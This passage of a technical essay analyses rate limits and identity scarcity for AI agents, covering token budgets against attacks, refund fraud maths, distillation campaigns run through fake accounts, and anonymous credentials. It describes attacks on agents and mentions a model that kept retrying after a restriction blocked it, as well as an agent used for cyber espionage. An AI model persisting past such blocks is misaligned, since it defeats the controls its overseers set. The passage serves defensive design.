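4. It adds a 2% margin, and raises the budget if the step's first request alone would need more.

Each step gets its budget once, and restarting the step, renaming the agent or trying again does not renew it. Before each model call, a gateway reserves the most that the call could cost, as in Khan's design.

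The researchers compared this system with an agent that followed the same steps without budgets, on 127 simulated customer-service and similar tasks. The budgets had little effect on honest work. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, the agent completed 76% of the tasks with or without budgets. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it completed 86% with budgets and 83% without. Total token use changed by less than 2% with either model. Qwen's success rate on the 39 retail tasks fell from 69% to 64%, a difference of only two tasks.

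The table shows the Qwen results for each attack at its strongest. Without an attack, the agent with no budgets used 179,400 tokens per task.

| Attack | Tokens without budgets | Tokens with budgets | Effect of budgets on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk text that the agent keeps rereading | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% to 43% |
| One very large reply from a tool | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points lower |
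| Repeated false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% to 48% |

The budgets helped most against the attack that departed furthest from normal use. The false errors raised consumption by only about a fifth, and the budgets saved just 5% against them. Any budget large enough for honest work also leaves room for an attack that stays close to normal use. The budgets also have a drawback under heavy attack, as the drop from 57% to 43% shows, because an agent that has used up its allowance on junk may have too little left for the task.

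### Attackers who can wait

The formula h(b + rD) assumes that someone eventually stops the agent. If nobody does, a cap changes only how long the attacker needs. To get n refunds through one agent takes

(n − b)/r hours.

With r = 12 and b = 6, an attacker can collect 1,000 refunds, worth $50,000, in three and a half days. Halving the refill rate extends this to a week, but the retailer still loses $50,000.

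A rate limit may not stop an attacker who has plenty of time. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation, which the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, that used its coding agent to break into other organisations' systems. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic*, the agent did 80–90% of the work against about 30 targets and made thousands of requests to the model, sometimes several a second. That is much faster than a person could work, so a limit on requests would have slowed the campaign. But spies can wait the 14 hours that 5,000 requests would take at one every ten seconds.

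Waiting would not be much of a burden for them either. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the British government institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

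A limit that made that run ten times slower would stretch it to 53 hours. The computing would still cost about $50, because providers charge by how much a model reads and writes, not by time. A real attack would be harder, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards and a setup error had given the model a head start. The simulation also had no security team, and the two days gained from the limit would help only a company that has one.

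A patient attacker can also hide among honest customers. Suppose an agent's honest refunds average a per hour and arrive independently. Over T hours, their number typically varies by about √(aT), the standard deviation. If an attacker adds e refunds an hour, the excess is eT. It begins to stand out when it reaches about three standard deviations, at

T = 9a/e².

By then the attacker has taken eT = 9a/e refunds, so halving the speed of the theft doubles the loss. For an agent that averages five honest refunds an hour, the figures are:

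| Improper refunds | Time until the excess stands out | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 an hour | 1.8 hours | $450 |
| 1 an hour | 45 hours | $2,250 |
| 1 every two hours | 7.5 days | $4,500 |
| 1 every ten hours | 6 months | $22,500 |

None of these attackers would normally hit the limit of 12 an hour. The retailer would also need to know its honest average exactly, but seasons and sales keep changing it, so the slower thefts might never stand out.

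Checking individual refunds works better against slow attackers than counting refunds does. If staff pick 2% of refunds at random and compare each with the order and the returned parcel, an attacker will get through an average of 50 improper refunds, worth $2,500, before staff find one, however slowly the attacker works. For an agent that issues 120 refunds a day, this means checking two or three. The method works only if staff can recognise an improper refund. The cap is still useful alongside it, because without a cap a fast attacker could take far more than $2,500 before anyone checked the first refund.

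### Refuse, delay or ask a person

When a refund would exceed the limit, the limiter can refuse it, hold it until a token is available, or pass it to a person.

Refusing is the simplest option, and it works at any hour. But on an ordinary day, about four of the fleet's customers would lose a refund they were owed, unless the agent tried again later. A refusal also may not stop an attacker's agent, or even an honest one, since OpenAI has described a long-running model that kept trying after a restriction blocked it.

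Holding the refund treats honest customers better. At 12 tokens an hour, a new token arrives every five minutes, so a customer who just misses one usually waits no longer than that. The guarantee b + rT still holds, because a held refund must use a token before it leaves. But a hijacked agent can fill the queue with thousands of requests, which the limiter will then release steadily for weeks. The queue therefore needs a maximum length, like the 100 places in HP's virus throttle, and reaching it should stop the agent.

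A human reviewer can tell a lost van from a hijacking, which the limiter cannot do. The whole fleet sends about four requests a day, so the reviewer has time to open each order. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers let through more and more dangerous commands as the requests went on, which is a good reason to keep the number of requests that low and not to show the reviewer every request during an attack. Approved refunds come on top of b + rD, so a reviewer who approves everything removes the cap.

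The retailer can combine the three. The limiter holds the first refund over the limit and releases it when a token arrives. If the same agent goes over the limit, say, three times within an hour, the limiter suspends it and alerts a reviewer, who checks whether the agent is working properly. An attacker who takes refunds as fast as possible then gets the burst of six, or $300, plus whatever the queue might release, and triggers the alarm within seconds instead of 45 minutes. On a day when the van really is lost, the reviewer can raise the limit for a few hours and let the queue clear.

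The right choice differs for other actions. An email can usually wait in a queue. The limiter can refuse an order lookup and let the agent try again, because lookups do little harm. A large payment to a new recipient should go to a person even if the bucket still has all its tokens.

### Telling the agent to wait

The 2012 internet standard that introduced status code 429, which web services use to refuse a caller who has sent too many requests, lets each service decide how to identify callers and what to count. A service can add a Retry-After header, which gives either the number of seconds to wait or the date and time to try again.

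Retry-After helps only once the caller has gone over the limit. The IETF has drafted two further headers that a service can send with every response, so that callers can slow down beforehand. One states the policy, such as 12 refunds an hour, and the other states how much of the quota remains and how soon it resets. A refusal from the refund service might look like this:

```
429 Too Many Requests
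Retry-After: 300
RateLimit-Policy: "refunds";q=12;w=3600
RateLimit: "refunds";r=0;t=300
```

Here q is the quota, w the window in seconds, r the number remaining (not the refill rate) and t the seconds until more is available. The format suits a window counter better than a token bucket, because a quota and a window don't show how large a burst the bucket allows. The headers are also only advisory, so a caller with refunds remaining can still get a refusal, for instance because the fleet's bucket is empty. An attacker can read the exact permitted rate from the headers, although anyone could find it by testing.

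How the agent responds to the message matters as much as the wording. Suppose an agent's bucket is empty and the next token is five minutes away. An agent that retries every second makes 300 attempts to get one refund through, and 200 such agents send the service 200 requests a second, all but a few of them useless. If the agent doubles its wait after each refusal, from 1 second to 2, 4, 8 and so on, its ninth retry succeeds after eight and a half minutes. If it waits for the time given in the Retry-After header, its first retry succeeds after five minutes.

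The agents should also add a random delay to the waiting time they receive. Otherwise, agents given the same waiting time retry in the same second, and if they share a bucket, one gets the new token and the rest have to wait again. Retries at several levels multiply. If the agent, its software library and the gateway each try up to four times, one refund can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests.

Retries by AI agents carry a further cost, because the model may have to reread the whole conversation before it decides to try again. At five cents an attempt and one attempt every ten seconds, a retry loop of the kind in Khan's catalogue would cost $432 a day without achieving anything. It is better for the ordinary software around the model to do the waiting, and to call the model again only when the action has succeeded or finally failed.

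Retrying after a 429 is safe in one respect, because the service has not carried out the action. After a timeout, however, the refund may have gone through and only the confirmation been lost, in which case a second attempt pays the customer twice. The usual remedy is to give each refund a unique identifier, so that the service can detect a repeat and return the original result. Similarly, when it is unclear whether an action took effect, Chen and colleagues' system first checks the business's own records, and it does not repeat the action if they don't settle the question.

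Their system also caps retries. It sets aside 10% of the run's total token budget for recovering from interruptions and allows at most three attempts. Successful attempts don't refill this reserve, so an attacker gains no extra budget by causing failures. Before each attempt, the system discards the untrusted material and rebuilds the agent's context from facts it has verified.

A hard stop alone would have limited spending, but without the recovery attempts the agent completed only 21% to 31% of its honest tasks under attack, depending on the attack. With them, it completed 55% to 64% and used less than 40% of the reserve.

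## When an agent splits its work across many identities

An operator whose agent has run out of tokens can wait for the next one or open another account. If each account has a bucket that holds b tokens and refills at rate r, then k accounts together can take up to

k(b + rT)

actions in time T. The retailer chooses k for its own agents, but outsiders choose it for themselves when they open customer accounts. Against them, a limit per account puts no ceiling on the total. It only makes each further action cost something.

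### The price of an action

Suppose an identity costs c dollars and lasts for a time L before the service bans it. Its bucket starts full, so it can take at most b + rL actions in its lifetime, and the operator pays at least

c/(b + rL)

for each one. If some identities last longer than others, L is the average. The limit makes an attack unprofitable only if this price is higher than what an action is worth to the attacker.

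Imagine a fraudster who orders $50 items from the retailer, tells the refund agent that the parcels never arrived, and keeps the goods. Counting refunds against orders doesn't prevent this, because the orders are real. They also cost the fraudster little, since each refund returns the money. The main expense is new customer accounts. Suppose each account's bucket holds two refunds and gains two a month. The fraudster then pays the following for each refund:

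| Cost of an account | Banned right after 2 refunds | Banned after a month (4 refunds) | Banned after a year (26 refunds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.025 | $0.004 |
| $0.26 | $0.13 | $0.065 | $0.01 |
| $4.93 | $2.47 | $1.23 | $0.19 |
| $200 | $100 | $50 | $7.69 |

The first three costs are average prices for verifying a fake account by text message in the UK, the US and Japan. At the US price, 2,500 accounts cost $650 in total. If each lasts a month, together they bring in 10,000 refunds, or $500,000 of goods. Each account would have to cost $200 for the fraud to stop being profitable.

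If the retailer bans fake accounts within a day, halving b doubles the price of a refund, but halving r does almost nothing because the refill has hardly started. If the accounts last a year, halving r raises the price by 86% and halving b raises it by only 4%. Either cut also reduces what honest customers can claim. Banning fake accounts after a month instead of a year makes each refund 6.5 times as expensive and takes nothing from honest customers, as long as the retailer bans the right accounts.

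### What a fake account costs

Many sites ask new users to confirm a phone number by entering a code sent by text, and a large market sells these codes to people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) tracked the daily price of a code in 197 countries and for more than 500 platforms. Over the year to July 2025, the average was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Prices also varied by platform, with worldwide averages of $0.08 for Shopify, $0.12 for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

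The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. Governments can therefore raise c considerably, but a shop benefits only if it requires a local number. If it accepts any number, fraudsters will buy theirs in the cheapest country. Prices around elections seem to reflect this. In the month before a national vote, they rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a number comes from. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country works just as well in another.

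The listed price understates the cost of a working account. When researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time and codes from another more than 90%. If buyers also pay for the failures, a $0.26 code comes to $1.24 per working account from the first vendor and at most $0.29 from the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of phone number, since many platforms reject virtual numbers but can't easily tell a physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's. A fraudster may also need an email address, a payment card and somewhere to receive parcels.

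Even at ten times the US price, 10,000 refunds would cost the fraudster only $6,500. A phone check deters abuse much better when each action earns little. If an account can send 20 spam messages before the service bans it, a $0.26 code adds 1.3 cents to the cost of each message, which may well be more than the message earns.

### Why a service can't simply detect duplicates

Security researchers call posing as many identities a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur argued that no large system can rule it out unless a central authority vouches for identities. The paper concerns peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers store files for one another. Keeping copies of a file under five identities gives no extra protection if all five belong to the same computer.

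In Douceur's model, participants know one another only through messages. They can use cryptography to prove that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but they can't use messages to prove that two keys have different holders. The model otherwise favours the defenders, for instance by assuming that every message arrives and that nobody can flood the network.

Without an authority, a participant can test newcomers itself by setting a task that one computer could not complete for two identities, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an attacker with 1,000 times that computer's resources can pass as 1,000 participants. The participant must also test all the newcomers at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use the same computer to solve puzzles for any number of identities, one after another.

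The alternative is to accept newcomers whom existing participants vouch for. If a newcomer needs q participants to vouch for it, q dishonest participants can admit as many fake identities as they like. Even a lone attacker with a weak computer can exploit vouching if the honest participants don't coordinate when they test newcomers. The attacker presents one identity to one group of q participants, a second to the next group, and so on. With 10,000 honest participants and q = 10, the attacker can get 1,000 identities accepted, each vouched for by 10 participants.

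To exclude Sybil attacks, all participants would need nearly equal resources, the whole system would have to test every identity at the same time, and an identity would need more participants to vouch for it than there are dishonest participants. Douceur proves the individual limits mathematically. The conclusion that no large system can meet the conditions is a practical judgement, but it is hard to dispute for AI agents. For example, some of a shop's customers use old phones and others could rent a data centre, and they don't all sign up at the same time.

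The argument doesn't imply that extra identities are free, since a puzzle for each new account still adds to c. It also no longer applies once there is an authority, and systems often rely on one implicitly. Douceur gives the example of systems that identify computers by network address, which depend on whoever allocates the addresses. The retailer similarly relies on phone companies and banks, but a phone company will sell one person many numbers. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that ensuring one identity per person in practice requires a manual or in-person check, which is expensive and slow. The authority also has to find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

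### Twenty-four thousand accounts at Anthropic

Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models without permission, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The companies had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

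That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, or 22 a day if spread over a month. A limit low enough to stop this would also turn away ordinary programmers. Each prompt looked harmless on its own, too. A typical one was a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and the pattern emerged only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts.

Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. In the price formula, each ban ends one L and costs the network one more c.

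The campaigns continued and grew. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Anthropic had already described an earlier stage of that campaign in a June letter to two US senators, which Reuters saw and The Standard reported. The use of each account varied enormously:

| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
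|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |

A daily limit of 100 exchanges per account would have cut Alibaba's busiest day by almost 90% but would hardly have affected the other three, unless a few accounts handled most of their exchanges. Alibaba could also have avoided that cut by using 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500. It evidently had spare accounts, because when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

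These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. In September, three US government agencies made similar accusations in a joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026).

Some of Anthropic's defences make each exchange less useful to an attacker instead of limiting the number of exchanges. For example, Claude now summarises its reasoning before it answers, so a stolen transcript is less useful for training another model. This lowers h in the bound k × N × h, so it works however many accounts the attacker has. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. This approach is harder for a retailer, because a refund is worth as much to a fraudster as to anyone else.

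### One and a half million agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon reported 1.5 million members. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone and counted about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each (*Hacking Moltbook*). The site had no limit on registrations, so a short program could create agents indefinitely. Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who tested this, told Fortune (2026) that registering a million would take minutes.

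The average of 88 is misleading because Nagli registered about 500,000 of the agents, according to The Daily Wire. Without them, the average falls to about 59. Most of the agents also did nothing. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected the site's posts over 40 days and found only 120,811 different authors. The number of identities can therefore be much larger than the number that are active, but idle ones still matter for rate limiting because each has an unused quota.

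If Moltbook had limited each agent to three posts a day, its 1.5 million agents could have made 4.5 million posts a day. The same limit applied to each owner would have allowed 51,000. However, one person can pose as several owners by opening more accounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that between 18% and 29% of the agents in each group studied belonged to Twitter accounts with no followers, which suggests that some people had opened accounts just to register agents.

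At first, Moltbook limited neither posting nor account registration, so nobody needed extra identities to dominate the site. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32% of 405,707 comments. A per-account limit would have stopped those four, but their operator could have registered thousands more for free.

### Limits on creating identities

The obvious remedy for Moltbook's problem is to make registration slower or more expensive. *SAGA* (2025), a proposed security system for agents, allows only users to register agents. An agent that copies itself has to give the copy its keys, so the two share one identity and one set of limits. This stops agents from multiplying their quotas on their own. Whether it stops a dishonest user depends on how many user accounts that person can open.

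A service can also cap the total number of new accounts. If the retailer admits 500 new customers a day and each account can get four refunds before a ban, new accounts can take at most 2,000 refunds a day in the long run, however many people open them. But a fraudster could fill all 500 places every morning for $130 at the US price, and honest newcomers would have to try again the next day.

Identity checks raise c the most, but they exclude honest people who have no suitable documents or don't want to hand them over. Anthropic limits this exclusion by asking for identification mainly when an account shows signs of abuse, such as reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters exploited most, so genuine students and small companies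 presumably now wait longer for an account.

Checks at sign-up don't prevent the use of stolen identities. The proxy services that Anthropic describes also used stolen payment cards, logins and API keys, some of them from legitimate companies. A stolen key comes with its owner's history and quota. The owner may have to pay for the thief's use and then lose access when the provider bans the key.

### A cap on the total

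The retailer can set one limit on refunds to all its customers together, like the bucket its 200 agents share. Unlike a per-account limit, this caps total refunds however many accounts there are, and the retailer doesn't have to work out which accounts are fake.

A cap on total refunds also lets an attacker crowd out honest customers. Suppose honest customers request 2,400 refunds a day, a fraudster with 1,800 accounts requests another 3,600, and the retailer caps the total at 3,000. If the limiter refuses requests at random, half of the 6,000 requests succeed. The fraudster gets 1,800 refunds worth $90,000, rather than $180,000 without the cap, and 1,200 honest customers go without a refund they are owed. The accounts would cost $468 at the US price, although the fraudster would also have to tie up money in the orders.

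Someone who only wanted to hurt the retailer could do the same with 3,600 one-dollar items if the cap limits the number of refunds. If it limits the dollars refunded, those items use up only $3,600 of the $150,000 daily total, and honest customers hardly notice.

Reserving part of the total for older accounts protects most honest customers. The retailer might keep 2,500 of the 3,000 refunds for accounts more than a year old and leave 500 for newer ones. If a tenth of honest requests come from new customers, those 240 honest requests compete with the fraudster's 3,600 for 500 refunds, and only about 31 succeed. The fraudster's takings fall to about $23,000, and older customers get all their refunds. Almost all the harm to honest customers falls on new ones, so the retailer should hold new customers' requests for review instead of refusing them.

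### Grouping accounts

If the retailer can tell that 1,800 accounts belong to one person, it can count all their requests against one quota, and k falls from 1,800 to 1. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. It now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, because banning them one at a time gives the organisation time to replace them.

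Grouping accounts by timing works only if each account acts often enough to show a pattern. Li tried to separate Moltbook agents that ran on a schedule from those that people prompted by hand, by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between each author's posts by their average. A low result meant regular, automatic posting, and a high one suggested human prompting. The method needs at least three posts per author, so Li could apply it to only 7,807 of the 22,020 agents in the data. Of those authors, 26.5% looked automatic, 36.8% looked human-prompted and 36.7% were ambiguous. Li was looking for human influence rather than common ownership, but grouping accounts by timing has the same weakness. An attacker who uses each account twice and then abandons it leaves only one gap per account, which is too few to show a pattern.

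Attackers can also split their work between companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation campaigns that used several providers, cloud platforms and resellers, and switched automatically when one blocked them. The agencies therefore recommend that companies compare what they see. That should reveal groups that no single company could find, but it also means sharing information about customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

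Grouping accounts can miss fake ones and flag honest ones. Family members may share a payment card, and students at a university may share a network address. When fakes are rare, even an accurate method can flag more honest accounts than fake ones. Suppose 10,000 of the retailer's million accounts are fake, and its method catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. It would flag 9,000 fake accounts and 9,900 honest ones.

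It is hard to measure how often bans hit honest users. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 1.45 million accounts banned in the second half of 2025, for all kinds of violations. Users filed 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans. These confirmed errors are about 0.1% of all bans, but more than 96% of bans were never appealed. Some of the users who didn't appeal will have been fraudsters with another account ready, and others may have been honest people who gave up.

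The response to a suspected group should therefore be mild at first. If the retailer makes a family of four share one refund bucket, they may have to wait for a second refund, whereas a ban would close their accounts. The three agencies also suggest subtly altering a model's responses to suspected distillers. This avoids alerting an attacker, but a wrongly suspected customer gets worse answers, doesn't know why and has no decision to appeal.

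### Allowances that grow slowly

A service can start new accounts with a small allowance and raise it over time. Suppose established accounts may send 100 messages a day, and a new account's limit rises steadily from zero to that level over 100 days. An account that the service bans after 10 days will have sent at most 50 messages, compared with 1,000 if it had started at the full rate. At $0.26 an account, the price of a message rises from 0.026 cents to 0.52 cents.

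In general, if the allowance takes time G to reach its full rate and the service bans the account earlier, at time L, the price rises by a factor of 2G/L, so slow growth and quick bans reinforce each other. This ignores the burst, which should be small for new accounts. If the service took the full 100 days to find the fake account, the price would only double.

Moltbook later added rate limits and some restrictions on new agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that hard constraints such as rate limits changed the agents' behaviour immediately, whereas the agents ignored advice such as upvoting good posts. This suggests that limits work on each agent, but it doesn't show that operators with many agents did less overall, since they could register more.

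Attackers can prepare for allowances that grow slowly by opening accounts early and leaving them idle. Some of the vendors in the Cambridge research "farm" accounts or resell existing ones. Age alone is therefore a poor reason to raise an allowance. Payments or completed orders are better reasons, because an attacker has to produce them separately for every account. Stolen accounts get around this requirement too, because their owners have already built up the history.

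The burden falls on honest newcomers, especially those with a lot to do at once. The three agencies advise AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance. A company that has just switched providers would do that too. The company can usually sign a contract and prove who it is, but a student with a deadline may have to wait.

### Real crowds and false ones

Many agents from one source may be acting for separate people rather than carrying out a Sybil attack. Suppose a courier loses a lorry carrying parcels for 500 people who use the same shopping assistant. The next morning, their 500 agents ask the retailer for refunds. The agents run the same software, connect from the same data centre and send similarly worded requests within minutes of one another. A fraudster with 500 accounts could produce identical traffic, but each of these customers is owed a refund.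 Any method that groups accounts by timing or behaviour would treat them as one identity.

A provider can just as easily mistake one company's traffic for that of many unrelated users. Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests that its own customers had written for their own purposes, so the requests varied as much as those of any large group of users. Yet Anthropic says Moonshot was behind all of them and kept at least some of the answers to train its models. MiniMax went further and set up a shell company that sold real customers access to US models, as a lawful reseller would, apparently to collect their exchanges with the models.

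*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that websites limit agents' request rates instead of blocking them. An agent that logs in for a user would get that user's allowance, and an anonymous agent would get the same allowance as an anonymous human visitor. This treats lawful fleets fairly, because 500 customers would get 500 allowances even if they all used the same assistant. But a fraudster who invents 500 users would also get 500 allowances, so the site still needs some assurance that its users are real and distinct.

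The assistant's operator could give that assurance, since it knows its customers. It would then be the kind of authority Douceur described, but a dishonest operator could vouch for any number of invented customers. The retailer could limit the damage by capping each operator's total and raising the cap as its customers' claims prove genuine.

For refunds, the retailer can also check evidence other than the traffic. If the claims are genuine, the courier's records should show that the 500 parcels were on the missing lorry. Payment cards with long histories and 500 separate home addresses would support the claims further, because they are hard to fake. A service that only publishes posts or answers questions has no parcels to trace, but it can ask users for more personal information or use cryptographic credentials that prove a user is entitled to a quota without revealing who the user is.

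## Making identities scarce without tracking users

A site that asks for more personal information can tell real customers from fake ones, but it also learns who they are and can track what they do. In June 2026, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, proposed a way to avoid this tradeoff. It argues that a site can stop abuse that depends on volume without knowing its visitors' names, as long as it can rate-limit each visitor. But the limit works only if each quota depends on something scarce that an attacker can't easily copy.

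### What can be scarce

The table compares seven candidates. The hardware and subscription prices are illustrative, and the phone prices are the ones the Cambridge researchers found in Russia and Japan.

| Source of scarcity | What another identity costs an attacker | Who has trouble getting one |
|---|---|---|
| Approved hardware | Another device, perhaps $100 second-hand | People with old devices or unapproved software |
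| Phone number | $0.08 to $4.93 for a code | People without their own number, or unwilling to share it |
| Paid subscription | Its price, perhaps $5 a month | People with little money or no payment card |
| Account in good standing | Months of upkeep, or the price of a stolen account | Newcomers |
| Proof of work | Computing time, often far less than a cent | People with slow devices |
| Payment for each action | Nothing, but every action costs a fee | People who can't spare the fee |
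| Proof of being a distinct person | Another person willing to enrol | People without documents, or unwilling to have their body scanned |

With Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, a device proves that it is genuine and runs approved software, and in return gets a limited batch of tokens to show to websites. Mozilla credits them with showing that rate limits are useful to sites, but objects that users have to buy devices from a few manufacturers and accept their rules about software. Google's Web Environment Integrity, abandoned in 2023, would also have certified the browser. Sites could then have admitted only browsers they approved of, which would have made launching a new one almost impossible. An agent in a data centre usually has no phone or laptop to provide such proof.

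An attacker pays as much for a subscription as anyone else. Mozilla gives the example of a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN sends many customers' traffic through shared addresses, so sites often limit or block those customers as a group. If the VPN company vouched for its subscribers, a site could limit each one separately. If an identity costs $5 a month and yields four fraudulent refunds before the site bans it, it adds $1.25 to the cost of each refund. An extra $1.25 per action would deter a spammer, but not someone who collects $50 from each refund.

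Some sites already use proof of work, a kind of computing puzzle, to slow down crawlers. Suppose each page request requires one second of computing, and an hour on one processor core costs five cents. A crawler that copies a million pages then needs 278 hours, which costs about $14. To make a $50 refund unprofitable for an attacker, the puzzle would have to take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks on a customer's phone if the phone is no faster than the attacker's core. Puzzles can make a flood of requests more expensive, but they won't deter actions worth more than a few cents.

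Charging for each action removes the advantage of having extra identities. At one cent an email, a million spam messages cost $10,000 whether they come from one account or 50,000, while someone who sends 20 emails a day pays 20 cents. For refunds, though, the fee would have to be close to the refund amount to deter false claims. The retailer could take a deposit and return it once a claim proves genuine, but then a customer who is owed $50 would have to pay the deposit before getting the refund.

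Only proof of being a distinct person, such as an iris scan or an identity document, is meant to give each person exactly one quota. The fraudster with 1,800 accounts would need 1,800 people willing to enrol and hand over their credentials. Paying them may be affordable where incomes are low. Anyone the system wrongly rejects also has no other way to get access.

Mozilla would let many organisations vouch for users in different ways and let each site choose which to accept. The hard part is showing a site that a user has something scarce without revealing who the user is.

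### Signing a number without seeing it

Privacy Pass, developed in 2018, solves a simpler version of this problem. It spared users of the anonymous browser Tor from repeatedly solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs. Its tokens are signed numbers, unrelated to those in a token bucket. An agent gets and uses one as follows:

1. The agent picks a random serial number and disguises it by combining it with a second random number.
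2. The issuer checks that the user is entitled to a token and signs the disguised number.
3. The agent removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the serial number.
4. The agent shows the site the serial number and the signature. The site checks the signature and refuses any serial number it has seen before.

This is a blind signature, and a toy example with small numbers shows why it works. All results are remainders after division by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the power 7, which only the issuer knows to do, and anyone can check a signature by cubing it. Suppose the agent's serial number is 5 and its second number is 2:

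- The agent sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7.
- The issuer signs the 7. Since 7⁷ leaves 28, it returns 28.
- The agent divides by 2 and gets 14.
- The site cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the site only 5 and 14. The issuer can't work out the serial number from 7, because a serial number of 1 disguised with 28 would also have produced 7. Real systems use numbers more than 600 digits long and scramble the serial number before signing it.

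If the issuer gives each user 100 tokens an hour, the user can make about 100 requests an hour. Cloudflare suggests that AI platforms check users by having them log in before the platform authorises their tokens. A platform that authorised too many tokens would risk losing the issuer's trust.

The limit doesn't prevent bursts, because a token stays valid until the issuer changes its signing key. If the key changes once a day, an agent can save up to 2,400 tokens and use them all at once. If it changes every hour, and sites accept only the current key, the agent can use 100 tokens just before the change and 100 just after, as with a fixed window. Sites also have to share the list of used serial numbers across their gateways. A retailer with three gateways and three separate lists would accept every token three times.

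Cloudflare names three further drawbacks. Issuing each token takes about half a kilobyte of messages, so issuing 1,000 takes about 500 kilobytes. A site can't cancel the tokens of a user who misbehaves. And an agent can't safely use the same token at two shops, because the shops could compare serial numbers and see that they had the same visitor. The 100 tokens therefore have to cover every site the agent visits, although each site would rather set its own limit.

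### One credential for many uses

Anonymous Rate-limited Credentials (ARC) replace the batch of tokens with a single credential that an agent can use up to N times at each site. For each use, the agent derives a one-time number from the credential's secret, the site's name and a position between 1 and N. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the number comes from a valid credential without revealing the secret. If the agent uses the same position twice at one site, it produces the same number, and the site refuses it. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies the scheme so that a site can't link one use to another. An agent can also use the credential several times at once.

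In 2006, Jan Camenisch and colleagues published a scheme that let people log in anonymously up to n times in each period. If someone went over the limit, the site could combine two of their logins to work out who they were.

The IETF's Privacy Pass group stopped developing ARC as an internet standard on July 22, 2026, according to the record of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026). The group had found no attractive version that would keep uses unlinkable once quantum computers exist, since someone could record today's traffic and link it later. Patton (2026), in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, thinks such computers could arrive as early as 2029. An attacker with one could forge the older Privacy Pass tokens, and so escape the limit, but could not link past uses to people, because the disguise that hides a token's serial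 number fits every possible serial number equally well.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) offer the same lasting privacy but work more like a prepaid card. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) describes an issuer that signs a balance together with a hidden serial number. Suppose an agent has 12 credits and an action costs 5. The agent reveals the old serial number and the amount, 5, but not the balance of 12. It then proves that the remaining balance, 7, is not negative by showing that it can write 7 in four binary digits, as 0111, without revealing the digits. Four binary digits can represent only 0 to 15, so an agent that had overspent could not produce the proof. The site signs a new token for the remaining 7 credits, without seeing that number, and the agent uses it next time.

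Because the site signs a new token after each use, it can also deduct more from the balance for a suspicious request, add credits for good behaviour, or refuse to return a token if it is confident that the request is part of an attack. However, the agent can make only one request at a time, since it has to wait for the new token.

Cloudflare measured how much work each scheme takes. The server times below combine its figures for issuing and checking 1,000 uses.

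| | Privacy Pass with blind signatures | ARC | ACT |
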